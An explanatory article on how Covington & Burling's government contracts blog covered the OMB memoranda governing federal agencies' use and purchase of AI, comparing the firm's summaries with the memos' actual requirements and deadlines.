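# Covington &amp; Burling's Inside Government Contracts blog on federal AI procurement and agency use of AI

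## The blog and the way federal AI rules reach contractors

Inside Government Contracts is a blog about US procurement law, the rules under which federal agencies buy goods and services. The law firm Covington & Burling publishes it, mainly for companies that sell to the government, and labels it "Attorney Advertising" at the foot of the page. Posts are sorted into more than seventy categories, from bid protests to cost accounting. The oldest posts in the artificial intelligence category date from 2018.

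Much of the blog's recent AI coverage is about four memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda bind federal agencies. Two cover how agencies govern the AI they use (M-24-10 and its replacement, M-25-21), and two cover how agencies buy AI (M-24-18 and its replacement, M-25-22). All four are addressed to agencies, so M-25-22 binds a firm that sells a chatbot to a federal department only through the firm's contract. The blog's lawyers therefore have to work out from a memo what the contract will probably contain.

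### The writers and where they publish

Nooree Lee, Robert (Bob) Huffman, Ryan Burnette and August Gweon regularly write the AI posts, often with colleagues from the firm's cybersecurity practice. *September 2024 Developments Under President Biden's AI Executive Order* (Huffman, Cassidy and colleagues, 2024), a typical monthly update, ends with biographies of its contributors. Lee negotiates AI agreements with the government for clients. Huffman defends contractors in lawsuits under the False Claims Act, the law that penalizes companies for false claims on federal money, and advises on who owns what when an agency buys AI. Burnette used to work in the White House's Office of Federal Procurement Policy, where he helped develop several executive orders on contracting. Susan Cassidy was in-house counsel at two large defense contractors.

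Covington publishes its coverage in several places, which makes it harder to follow than it should be. Some blog posts cover a single document. For about two years, monthly posts also summarized the administration's actions on AI. Longer analyses may go out as client alerts on the firm's main site, cov.com. Covington also runs other blogs that share material with Inside Government Contracts. Covington's *Trump Administration Issues AI Action Plan and Series of AI Executive Orders* (2025) ran on both Inside Energy & Environment and Inside Government Contracts. Covington's *November 2024 Developments Under President Biden's AI Executive Order* (2024) appears on Inside Global Tech as a single paragraph referring readers to the full update on the procurement blog.

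*The White House Sets Forth Vision For AI Procurement And Deployment*, by Lee, Huffman and colleagues (2025), is the most formal item. It is a Briefing Paper, Issue 25-10 of September 2025, in a monthly series that Thomson Reuters publishes for government contracts practitioners. It covers the AI Action Plan of July 2025, a White House list of 103 policy recommendations, and the three executive orders that President Trump signed alongside it. The OMB memos get only a few lines of the main text. One of the orders lets agencies buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The paper's central argument is about the contracting officer (the official who signs for the agency), who will have to decide whether a given model qualifies. Lee and colleagues expect that official to get little practical guidance and to have a heavy workload already.

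The paper closes with five guidelines for companies. The most concrete is to prepare for new contract terms, including those that agencies add to contracts already signed, and to keep documents that prove compliance. Noncompliance could lead to a contract claim or a False Claims Act investigation. The authors also predict that AI procurement rules may become a proxy for national AI regulation, but they offer little evidence beyond the prominence of procurement in the Action Plan. The endnotes may be the best part for a researcher, since they give the official title, date and location of all four OMB memos.

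### From statute to subcontract

A federal AI rule goes through several stages before it binds a supplier, and most of the rules discussed here began with Congress or the president. Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act in late 2022, and *OMB Issues AI Acquisition Guidance*, from NCMA, an association of contracting professionals, traces what followed. The Act required OMB's director to develop an "initial means" of ensuring that AI contracts address matters such as privacy, civil rights and data ownership. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 also required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' own use of AI, which OMB did in M-24-10. M-24-18 then drew on both the Act and the order, according to Covington's 2024 client alert on the memo, *OMB Releases Requirements for Responsible AI Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

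Next, each agency turns the memo into its own policy. M-24-10 required agencies to post compliance plans by September 24, 2024. Huffman and colleagues counted at least 31 plans by October 4 and found that agencies planned to assess risk in different ways. The Treasury, for example, planned to use audit recommendations and supply-chain checks that OMB had not asked for. A vendor that sells to two agencies may therefore face different requirements from each under the same memo.

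The company first sees the policy in a solicitation, the document in which an agency describes what it wants to buy and on what terms. If the company wins, those terms become contract clauses. Many standard clauses come from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the general rules for federal purchasing, and changing the FAR normally takes a formal rulemaking with public comment. Agencies don't have to wait for a rulemaking. The law firm Wiley wrote in *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition Will Impact Government Contractors* (2024) that a FAR update might be years away, but contractors would see M-24-18's terms in solicitations within months.

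One shortcut is a deviation, an authorized departure from the acquisition regulations that an agency can apply before any formal rulemaking. The FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, issued its first model deviation texts on May 2, 2025, as part of a rewrite of the whole FAR that began that year. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains that these texts do not bind contractors directly. They became binding when agencies wrote them into contracts, including existing ones, through "mass modifications" that change the terms for many companies at once. Formal rulemaking came later. In its autumn 2026 coverage, Covington was still examining a proposed rule for one part of the FAR, and that proposal differed from the deviation text in some respects.

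The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide purchasing contracts, has taken the same route with AI, using its own supplement to the FAR, the GSAR. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is a draft clause marked "GSAR Deviation". It borrows one definition from M-25-22 and another from the Advancing American AI Act, and states that contracting officers "must insert" the clause in contracts for AI. GSA released the draft on March 6, 2026, through a routine update of its standing catalogue of contracts, with a very short time for comments, according to Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that a heavily revised version followed in June. By the autumn, Covington was telling readers that the final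 clause had taken effect, about a year and a half after M-25-22.

The last link is flow-down, a requirement that a contractor pass a contract term on to its subcontractors and suppliers. Executive Order 14398, which concerns diversity, equity and inclusion practices at contractors, provides an example from outside AI. Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026) describes agencies adding a FAR clause under that order to new contracts and, by modification, to old ones, while contractors pass the requirements down to their subcontractors. A small software firm may thus take on a federal duty without dealing with a federal agency. That account mentions no OMB memo; the links are typical, but an administration can skip one.

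### The four memos in order

The dates below come from the Briefing Paper's endnotes and the client alert, apart from the date of the Act.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Congress passes the Advancing American AI Act |
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| March 28, 2024 | OMB issues M-24-10, on agency use of AI |
| September 24, 2024 | Date on M-24-18, on buying AI; OMB releases it on October 3 |
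| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 |
| January 23, 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179 |
| April 3, 2025 | OMB issues M-25-21 (use) and M-25-22 (buying) |

M-24-18 has two dates. Covington's lawyers call it the "October 2024 OMB Memo" in the alert but list it under September in the Briefing Paper. The memo's general deadline for new solicitations, March 23, 2025, was probably counted from the earlier date, since it falls exactly 180 days after September 24.

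The gap at the start of 2025 can also mislead readers. Biden's order ended on January 20, but OMB did not replace the memos until April 3, when the White House (2025) presented the new pair as revisions that Trump's order had called for. When the March 23 deadline arrived, the order behind M-24-18 had ended but OMB had not yet replaced the memo. The Advancing American AI Act remained in force after the change of president, and GSA's 2026 draft clause still relied on its definition of an AI system.

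### Where Covington covered each memo

Inside Government Contracts covered M-24-10 only briefly. Covington's *October 2023 Developments Under President Biden's Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2023) mentioned OMB's draft, though the post acknowledges that OMB released it on November 1. Covington's *March 2024 Developments Under President Biden's Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2024), a post mostly about software security, gave the final memo one paragraph at the end and linked to a fuller analysis. Covington's *OMB Issues First Governmentwide AI Policy for Federal Agencies* (2024), on the sister blog Inside Privacy, covers the memo in more detail. Its authors include Huffman and Burnette, along with lawyers from the privacy and technology side of the firm.

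Covington's detailed analysis of M-24-18 is in a client alert on cov.com. The blog's monthly update for September 2024, published on October 11, a week after the memo's release, doesn't mention it. If the blog does cover the memo, it is most likely in the October update.

Only the 2025 pair of memos got a full post on the blog itself. The post appeared on April 8, 2025, five days after the memos, and covers both. Thomson Reuters republished it on April 21 as *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements for federal agency AI procurement, use* (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025).

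### AI coverage from 2018 to 2026

In 2018 and 2019, Covington's early posts summarized congressional testimony by the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor), the creation of a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center at the Pentagon, and the Defense Department's first AI strategy. The posts had little to do with contract terms, and their general lesson was that contractors should pay attention to AI because the government cared about it.

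Executive Order 14110 led Covington to add AI, from October 2023, to its existing monthly series on Biden's 2021 cybersecurity order. By the following summer there was enough AI material for a separate post, and Covington's *August 2024 Developments Under President Biden's AI Executive Order* (2024) covered only AI. After the change of administration, the firm started a new series on Trump's AI actions. The blog's AI page for this period mixes the monthly posts with single pieces on a proposed rule that would make companies report advanced AI models and large computing clusters to the Commerce Department, on contractors' use of AI in hiring, and on government restrictions on the Chinese model DeepSeek.

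The monthly AI series appears to have stopped in August 2025. The last installment found is *July 2025 AI Developments Under the Trump Administration* (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025), dated August 19. The cybersecurity series continued. A late 2025 Covington listing shows a combined cybersecurity post for August, September and October, but no AI counterpart. The listings may omit a later AI installment, but they are unlikely to omit a regular monthly series.

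The blog continued to cover AI in individual posts. In early 2026, Lee, Barna and colleagues (2026) discussed two Defense Department memoranda of January 9 in *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. Later posts covered the Energy Department's choice of 278 AI research projects, a June 2026 executive order on advanced AI, and GSA's new clause. This is less convenient for readers, because the monthly posts gave a running record that included steps too small for a post of their own. From late 2025 on, readers have to assemble that record from separate posts.

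### What the authors look for

Covington's lawyers write openly from the contractor's point of view. On its practice page, *Government Contracts*, the firm describes representing contractors in lawsuits and defending them against large injury and damage claims. The firm also advertises through its blog, which gives it some reason to conclude that contractors need a lawyer to handle a new rule.

The M-24-18 alert shows this effect. It restates the memo section by section and adds occasional comments, mostly about vendors. It advises them to expect harder bargaining over intellectual property, to mark confidential documents correctly before handing them over, and to watch for audits and for incident-reporting rules that vary by agency. The alert adds no comment when it restates the rule on people whom an AI-assisted decision may harm, who may be entitled to notice and an appeal.

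EPIC's *OMB Finalizes Long-Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* (2024), published the day OMB issued M-24-10, differs from Covington's coverage in emphasis. It puts first the assessment of an AI system's impact before use and the notice owed to individuals. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, is a public-interest group that had campaigned for those practices, so its reading is partisan too. Covington's slant is in its advice rather than its summaries, which also cover protections for the public. The Inside Privacy post, for example, lists the duties to reduce algorithmic discrimination and to offer affected people a remedy.

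The official texts lack that advice. Lawyers who negotiate these contracts are well placed to guess which sentence in a memo is likely to cost a vendor money. Their posts are also useful for the order of events and for deadlines. But the memo itself is the source to read for definitions, exceptions, and what an agency must do as opposed to what it should consider doing, because small errors in wording matter there. The Inside Privacy post, for example, describes agencies implementing "proscribed safeguard practices", where "proscribed" (forbidden) is plainly a mistake for "prescribed". The same post gives December 1, 2024 as the deadline for those safeguards, which was correct when it was written, but OMB replaced the underlying memo four months after that date.

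## Rules for agencies that use AI: M-24-10 and M-25-21

OMB memos M-24-10 and M-25-21 set requirements for agencies before and while they use AI. The memos also affect suppliers, because an agency that has to test a model needs access to it or documents about it, which often only its developer can provide. M-25-21 kept more of M-24-10 than the change of president might suggest.

### M-24-10 in Covington's summary

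*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by then OMB director Shalanda Young (2024), sets out the rules in 34 pages. Covington's post on Inside Privacy summarizes them in five bullet points. Most of the summary is accurate, but the lawyers sometimes misstate which agencies have a duty, and they present one recommendation as a requirement.

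Every agency had 60 days to name a Chief AI Officer, according to Covington. Agencies listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act, which are the cabinet departments and some other large agencies, also had to convene an AI governance board in that period. Covington's post says every agency had to do so, but smaller agencies could coordinate in other ways. The deputy secretary had to chair each required board, and its members had to include procurement and legal officials.

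Covington correctly gives the deadline for compliance plans as 180 days. It leaves out that an agency that did not use AI and did not expect to could instead publish a statement saying so. Agencies also had to publish a new plan or statement every two years until 2036.

The yearly inventory lists an agency's AI uses, and from 2024 agencies also had to mark those that affected rights or safety. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies did not have to list individual uses. Covington mentions the report to OMB but not the public version that agencies had to post on their websites, which lets a vendor see how its competitors' customers use AI.

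Covington correctly quotes the memo's requirement that agencies share custom-developed code, including models and model weights (the numbers that determine a model's output), and release it as open source. The requirement did not cover off-the-shelf commercial models, because they are not custom-developed. The memo also made an exception where a contract prevented the agency from sharing, so a company could protect itself by negotiating such a term.

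The post's clearest error is its claim that the memo requires agencies to update their authorization processes for services under FedRAMP, the program that clears cloud services for federal use. The memo does not mention FedRAMP. It says agencies "should update, as necessary," how they authorize information systems in general. A cloud company that read only the post might have prepared for a requirement that OMB had not imposed.

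### Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI

M-24-10 applied its strictest rules to two categories of AI, rights-impacting and safety-impacting. AI was rights-impacting if its output was a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or entity that had a legal or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunity or access to critical government services. AI was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. An appendix listed 14 safety-impacting purposes, such as running dams, and 14 rights-impacting purposes, such as scoring credit, and presumed that AI used for a listed purpose belonged in that category.

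Agencies had to apply nine minimum practices to both safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI, including an impact assessment, testing in real-world conditions, evaluation by someone who had not helped develop the system, and monitoring. They had to apply six more to rights-impacting AI, covering discrimination, public consultation, notice, appeals and opting out. Covington's post combines the two lists, so a reader could think an agency had to offer appeals or assess fairness for a system that only affected safety. It also says that "some agencies" would need to adopt the practices, although the memo exempted only the intelligence agencies.

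The penalty is a more serious omission for a vendor. After December 1, 2024, an agency had to stop using AI that did not comply, unless OMB had granted an extension of up to a year or the Chief AI Officer had waived a requirement. Before that date, officials could ask vendors to help voluntarily with new documents or tests, and a vendor that refused might lose the agency as a customer.

### M-25-21 and high-impact AI

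*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) is M-25-21, which Vought issued as OMB's director under President Trump. It applies to new and existing AI that agencies develop, use or acquire, and like M-24-10 it makes exceptions for the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department. It keeps Chief AI Officers, governance boards, compliance plans and inventories. Agencies must still share custom code inside the government, but now have to publish it only "where practicable".

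One category, high-impact AI, replaces the earlier two. It covers AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
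- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources

The definition no longer includes the environment. The list of presumed uses is also shorter, with 15 entries, and drops election systems, emotion detection and student monitoring.

M-25-21 changed how the list works, which Covington's April 2025 post does not mention. Under M-24-10, the presumption covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" a listed decision. Under M-25-21, it covers AI that serves as a principal basis for one, which is the same test as in the definition. An agency can therefore more easily conclude that a tool that only influences its staff falls outside the rules.

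Covington counts six minimum practices: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, training and oversight, human review with a chance to appeal, and feedback from users and the public. The memo lists seven because it separates operator training from human oversight. The difference has no practical effect, but a company checking its product against the memo should use the memo's numbering.

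The post also omits the exemption for pilots. A small, short trial can proceed without the full set of practices if the Chief AI Officer certifies it and, when possible, the people affected can choose whether to take part. Vendors often begin with a pilot, so they may face the full requirements only when the agency wants to expand it.

### What OMB dropped

Covington says M-25-21 omits four safeguards for rights-impacting AI: assessing effects on equity and fairness, mitigating algorithmic discrimination, notifying people harmed by a decision, and letting people opt out. It is right about notice and opting out, but only partly right about discrimination.

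M-24-10 required agencies to test whether a model performed worse for some demographic groups, to check whether other data acted as a proxy for a protected trait, and to stop using the model if they could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. M-25-21 omits those instructions and does not prescribe another way to measure discrimination. Agencies must still describe in their impact assessments any data about legally protected classes, where applicable, and any plans to mitigate harms "such as unlawful discrimination". They must also monitor for possible violations of civil rights law.

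M-24-10 required human review and a possible remedy only for rights-impacting AI. M-25-21 widened this protection by applying its appeals practice to all high-impact AI, "when appropriate".

The administration argues that the shorter list will speed up AI adoption. In the White House announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed a widening gap in adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation* reported that Lynne Parker, a senior official in the White House science office, also welcomed the removal of unnecessary restrictions. In these statements, neither official identified a safeguard that had delayed a project, and the minimum practices had been compulsory for only four months.

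The main practical objection comes from Bonner and Ali, lawyers at the firm HWG, who warn that fewer listed examples will leave more ambiguity and could lead agencies to treat similar systems differently. They still expect many of the same systems to get scrutiny as before. They also see less emphasis on discrimination, civil rights and the environment. EPIC, which had campaigned for notice to affected people, would presumably object most to the removal of that notice.

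Dropping the notice requirement is probably the hardest change to defend. M-25-21 keeps the right to appeal, but a person who does not know that AI contributed to a decision has little reason to question its role. Agencies already write to the people they turn down, and adding a sentence to the letter would cost little. Testing for disparities and running a separate process for people who opt out are much more expensive, so the argument that these requirements are too bureaucratic is stronger.

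Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that two executive orders from Trump's first term had already called for risk-based principles and agency inventories. Covington also traces the 2025 memos to one of those orders. Continuity is a fair description of the offices and paperwork, but less so of the protections for individuals.

### An example: screening disability claims

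Suppose an agency buys a model that reads applications for disability benefits and marks those unlikely to qualify. An examiner then makes the decision.

M-24-10 would presume this use to be rights-impacting because its appendix lists decisions on eligibility for critical government services, and the model significantly influences those decisions. Only the Chief AI Officer could decide otherwise, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days.

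M-25-21 also lists the adjudication of benefits among the uses it presumes to be high-impact, but the agency must still ask whether the model's output is a principal basis for the result. An official might document that it is not, and notify the Chief AI Officer, if examiners read every file in full, but that conclusion would be hard to support if they barely look at the files the model has marked. Having a person sign the decision is not enough to rule out high-impact status, because the memo states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

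The table assumes that both memos' rules cover the model. The last column is inferred from the agency's duties, because neither memo provides contract wording for those duties.

| Task | M-24-10 | M-25-21 | Likely request to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the data | Document its origin, quality and representativeness | Summarize the data and its fitness for the purpose | A description of the training data |
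| Test the model | Test in real-world conditions | Test before deployment and plan for risks | Access for trial queries, or results on the agency's own test files |
| Compare results across demographic groups | Required | Not expressly required | Accuracy figures by group |
| Tell rejected applicants about the AI | Required | Not required | A plain account of what the model does |
| Offer human review | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate | A record of the output in each case |
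| Let applicants opt out | Required where practicable | Not required | A way to process a file without the model |
| Monitor the model in use | Continuous, with human review at least yearly | Continuous, with periodic human review | Logs and warning of updates |

A supplier under M-25-21 could therefore expect most of the same requests, with fewer about fairness and opting out, though agencies could still ask for more. Suppliers also have a commercial interest in whether an agency classifies a use as high-impact, and Bonner and Ali advise them to make sure the agency has all the relevant facts before it decides. This advice is reasonable, but it also gives a vendor an opportunity to understate how influential its product is.

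### Two readings from April 2025

Covington noted that the 2025 memos do not mention the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes a widely used framework for managing AI risk. The firm suggested that the omission could mean a less active role for NIST, or at least more freedom for agencies to decide whether to use its standards. Covington also noted that NIST was still working on AI standards.

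M-25-21's omission of NIST's framework gave agencies little new freedom, because M-24-10 had only encouraged them to draw on it. The omission was also a poor guide to what the administration wanted from NIST, whose role changed in 2025 but did not obviously shrink. In June, the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in July the AI Action Plan gave the center work on evaluating advanced models for national security risks.

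M-24-10 and M-25-21 both exempt AI that is part of a national security system, which is roughly one used for intelligence, military command or weapons. President Biden issued a separate memorandum on such AI in 2024. Covington thought the Trump administration would probably revoke or significantly revise it, because it contained some of the same types of provisions that OMB had just changed.

The footnotes of the two OMB memos give this some support. M-24-10 cited the coming national security memorandum and existing guidance from the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. M-25-21 cites the same guidance but omits the memorandum, although Biden had issued it by then. (Covington mentions only the Defense Department's guidance.) OMB evidently did not want to send agencies to the Biden memorandum, but the omission did not revoke it, and it is unclear whether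 it was later revoked. A contractor working on such a system should check the memorandum's status before relying on it.

### How agencies have carried out M-25-21

M-25-21 required compliance plans from all agencies, and AI strategies from the large ones, by September 30, 2025. National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Roll Out AI Strategy Plans* (2025), an article by the law firm Ogletree Deakins, found that the departments of Homeland Security, Energy, State and Veterans Affairs, GSA and several other agencies had published strategies. The article also lists the National Archives, the Federal Reserve Board and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. None of these three had to write a strategy, so some of the documents were probably compliance plans.

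The plans give officials power over whether agencies can use a vendor's product. At Veterans Affairs, the Chief AI Officer can suspend or end any use that fails the minimum safeguards, and the chief information officer at the consumer bureau can do the same. The National Archives plans three checks on high-impact AI: a risk assessment by the system's owner, validation by independent technical and security teams, and written acceptance of the risk by a senior official. It will grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances". Ogletree Deakins expects contractors to face longer reviews where rights or safety are at stake, which seems likely at the National Archives given its three checks.

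Agencies then had until December 29, 2025 to update their internal policies on data, security and privacy, and until April 3, 2026 to document the minimum practices for high-impact AI or safely stop using it. It is unclear how many agencies met the April deadline or how many high-impact uses there now are across the government. The memo makes compliance hard to judge from outside, because agencies need only be ready to report their documentation of the practices to OMB. They must publish summaries of their waivers, but an agency that has waived nothing may have complied fully or may be late.

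### AI in the evaluation of bids

Agencies also use AI to help choose their contractors. Trax International, which lost a contract to support the White Sands Missile Range, has asked the US Court of Federal Claims to make the Army re-evaluate the bids. According to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026), Trax alleges that the Army's AI hallucinated (produced false statements) several times and made Trax's bid look weaker than the winner's. *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (Robles, 2026) reports that the Defense Department is increasingly using AI in "high-impact" bid evaluations.

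A lawyer told Washington Technology that more such protests are likely, but that misuse could be hard to prove if agencies do not report the AI as high-impact. M-24-10 and M-25-21 do little to help a losing bidder prove it. M-24-10 exempted AI used solely to evaluate a potential vendor for a purchase. M-25-21 dropped the exemption, but it does not list contract awards among its presumed high-impact uses, and it is debatable whether losing a contract counts as losing access to a government program or resource. The Defense Department does not have to list its individual AI uses in any case.

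The FAR may help bidders more. Jessica Tillipman, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, points to a provision that lets the official who selects the winner use other people's analyses but requires that official to exercise independent judgment and document the reasons for the decision. An official who copied a chatbot's comparison of two bids would have trouble meeting that standard, but the losing company would have to find out about the copying to object to it.

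Agencies vary in whether they tell bidders that AI may help evaluate proposals. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* describes a Special Operations Command solicitation that told bidders AI might summarize proposals and flag weaknesses, but people would make every final judgment. National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) reports that many solicitations contain no such notice, even though evaluators may be using generative AI.

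No acquisition rule yet governs how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids. On October 27, 2026, Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* reported calls for the FAR Council to fill that gap. Even a rule that only required agencies to disclose their use of AI and keep its output in the decision record would let a company in Trax's position test its claim.

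## Contract terms for agencies that buy AI: M-24-18 and M-25-22

M-24-18 and M-25-22 list the terms that agencies should include in contracts to buy AI. *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-24-18; Young, 2024) is 36 pages long. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025), which replaced it, is 13 pages long. M-25-22 drops the special terms for generative AI, biometrics and incident reporting, but it extends some testing terms to more contracts. Covington's most detailed commentary is on M-24-18, whose general terms were in force for only eleven days.

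### What counts as buying AI

Both memos cover AI systems and services that agencies acquire, including ordinary software with a built-in AI feature. They do not apply to the intelligence agencies, to AI bought as a component of a national security system, or to most AI bought for basic research.

The memos don't govern AI that a contractor uses incidentally, such as a chatbot that a consulting firm chooses to use when writing a report. The firm may still have to disclose it, since M-25-22 tells agencies to decide whether a solicitation should require disclosure. Young advises agencies to ask vendors about such uses, and gives the example of a company that uses an AI model to forecast traffic when recommending which roads to repair.

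The exception for common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that corrects grammar, is harder to apply. Agencies have to ask whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. A word processor that an agency buys mainly for its AI would probably fail the second test.

Covington (2024) points out that this exception is narrower than the FAR's definition of a commercial product. The FAR definition still covers a product after minor modifications or modifications of a kind customary in the market, while the memo's exception makes no allowance for either. A company that adapts its software for an agency could therefore keep its commercial status under the FAR, along with the simpler buying procedures, and still have to accept the memo's AI terms.

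M-24-18 illustrated this with a customized word processor, which that memo would probably cover. M-25-22 drops the example but keeps the test. Covington's April 2025 post oversimplified the new memo by describing it as aimed at software used primarily for AI. M-25-22 would probably also cover a case-management system built for one agency with a small AI feature, because that system is not widely available to the public.

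### When the terms applied

The schedule in M-24-18 confirms that OMB counted the 180 days to March 23, 2025 from the date on the memo, not from its release in October.

Agencies had until November 1, 2024 to identify their contracts for rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI, including those already signed, and until December 1 to bring them into compliance with M-24-18. For other AI, the memo's terms applied later, to solicitations issued from March 23, 2025 and to options that agencies exercised after that date to extend existing contracts. Covington's alert mentions the solicitations but not the options, which matter most to a company that already has a contract.

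M-25-22 replaced M-24-18 on April 3. A timeline in the Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) instead shows Executive Order 14148 rescinding M-24-18 in January. The April date is more reliable because M-25-22 states that it rescinds M-24-18. Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) also notes that a separate order of January 23 directed OMB to revise M-24-18, which would make little sense if it had already been rescinded.

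M-25-22 ended M-24-18's terms immediately, but its own terms apply only to solicitations issued from September 30, 2025, and to options exercised after that date. For almost six months, neither memo's general terms applied to new solicitations, though agencies could choose to include similar ones. Agencies had to start using the new terms three months before the December 29 deadline for updating their buying procedures, so the first contracts under M-25-22 probably varied a good deal.

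### What M-24-18 asked of vendors

The blog's October 2024 update includes only a short summary of M-24-18 by Covington. The client alert is a good guide to the memo's subjects but less reliable on how binding each term was.

Covington told contractors that agencies must write contract terms giving them access to whatever they need to understand how a vendor trained a model, including training logs. Under the memo's milder wording, agencies "should" include such terms, "may consider" asking for logs, and should get detailed documentation of the training where practicable. Covington advised contractors to expect a large volume of documents and to mark proprietary ones correctly, which is still sensible because one unmarked log could expose a company's methods. The alert omits a firmer term that required contracts to address disclosure of copyrighted material in the training data.

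Covington expected harder negotiations over intellectual property. M-24-18 required contracts to state what the government and the contractor each own. It also directed agencies to avoid vendor lock-in, in which an agency depends on one supplier because switching would cost too much. The alert quotes the memo's example of an agency that needs "unlimited rights" to some of what a contractor delivers.

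The memo's section on competition, which the alert doesn't discuss, better supports Covington's prediction. Where relevant and practicable, contracts had to give agencies broad rights to use, disclose and distribute code, data and models first produced under the contract. That would exclude a developer's existing model, so the dispute would mostly be about versions adapted for the agency and software written for it. The same section asked vendors to drop egress fees (charges for moving data out of a cloud service) and generally to let agencies share price information with one another. A cloud company might care about those terms as much as about intellectual property.

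The testing terms applied to rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. For any independent evaluation, agencies had to use data they had defined themselves and, as far as practicable, keep it from the vendor. A company that has seen the test data could tune its model to pass. The vendor had to allow enough access and time for testing in real-world conditions, or supply results detailed enough for others to reproduce where practicable. Contracts could not stop an agency from disclosing the results. Covington describes these terms but doesn't say what they would mean for contractors.

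The memo had separate terms for generative AI bought for general use across more than one part of an agency. The alert understates one of them by saying that vendors "may" have to document their testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), when the memo required agencies to demand this. Covington again recommended careful marking of proprietary documents. It also described a duty to label any generated output that people could mistake for reality, but the memo covered only audio, images and video, so a chatbot's text needed no watermark.

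Contracts for AI that identifies people by their faces, fingerprints or other physical traits were supposed to address accuracy across different groups, testing by NIST where practicable, and detailed logs of use. Covington thought the logs could increase the risk of audits, which seems right because they would give an auditor a record of each search and its result.

The last major term required vendors to have a process for reporting serious incidents involving rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI. They had to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing an incident had occurred, or in a "timely manner" based on its severity. Agencies had to include this term "to the greatest extent practicable", a qualification that the alert omits. Each agency would decide what counted as serious. The memo's examples range from material property damage to loss of life.

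Covington warned that reporting rules would differ from agency to agency, as they already did for cybersecurity incidents. A company selling one product to five agencies could have had to follow five definitions of an incident. This was probably the alert's most useful warning, although M-25-22 removed the reporting term before the differences had much time to develop.

### What M-25-22 changed

M-25-22 declares a policy to "buy American" and to maximize the use of AI developed and produced in the United States. Covington found this emphasis stronger than in the Biden memos but noted that both parties have supported domestic preferences in procurement. Lee and colleagues later advised companies to consider the effects on chips, hardware, infrastructure and energy as well as software. The memo doesn't define American AI or tell agencies how much weight to give it when they compare bids, so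 vendors can't do much with the policy until a solicitation sets specific criteria. For example, it is unclear how an agency should treat a model that an American company trained on imported chips.

Under M-25-22, agencies' processes should ensure that contracts permanently bar vendors from using non-public agency data, or outputs produced from it, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. Covington's post presents this as one of the memo's specific requirements. M-24-18 had already recommended almost the same ban, but Covington's 2024 alert didn't mention it, so someone who read only Covington's two accounts could easily think the ban was new.

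M-25-22 encourages agencies to include protections against vendor lock-in in solicitations, and it requires contracts to address lock-in where applicable. Covington understates this requirement when it writes that agencies are "encouraged" to include protective terms in contracts. The terms can include agency staff training, data and models that can be moved to another supplier, rights to code and models produced under the contract, and clear licensing and pricing. M-25-22 omits the earlier explicit request to drop egress fees, but agencies can still favor vendors that avoid minimum spending requirements or charge uniform public prices.

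The memo also strongly encourages performance-based contracting, in which the agency specifies the result it wants and leaves the method to the vendor. For example, a benefits agency might specify how accurately a system must sort claims and tie part of the payment to that figure. The memo encourages agencies to require a vendor to return to an earlier version of a model if an update performs worse.

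Covington's post doesn't mention the change to testing. M-25-22 includes its testing terms in the general list for AI contracts, while M-24-18 limited them to riskier categories. Under the new memo, vendors should not have access to the test data, and the earlier qualifier "to the extent practicable" is gone. The new memo is more favorable to vendors in one respect, because it protects only an agency's right to disclose test results internally.

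| Subject | M-24-18 | M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|
| General start date for solicitations | March 23, 2025 | September 30, 2025 |
| Training commercial AI on agency data | Recommended ban | Ban on using non-public data without consent, through agency processes |
| Training documentation | Recommended; logs optional | Encouraged; more for high-impact AI |
| Testing on data hidden from the vendor | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI | AI contracts generally |
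| General-use generative AI | Detailed mandatory terms | No separate terms |
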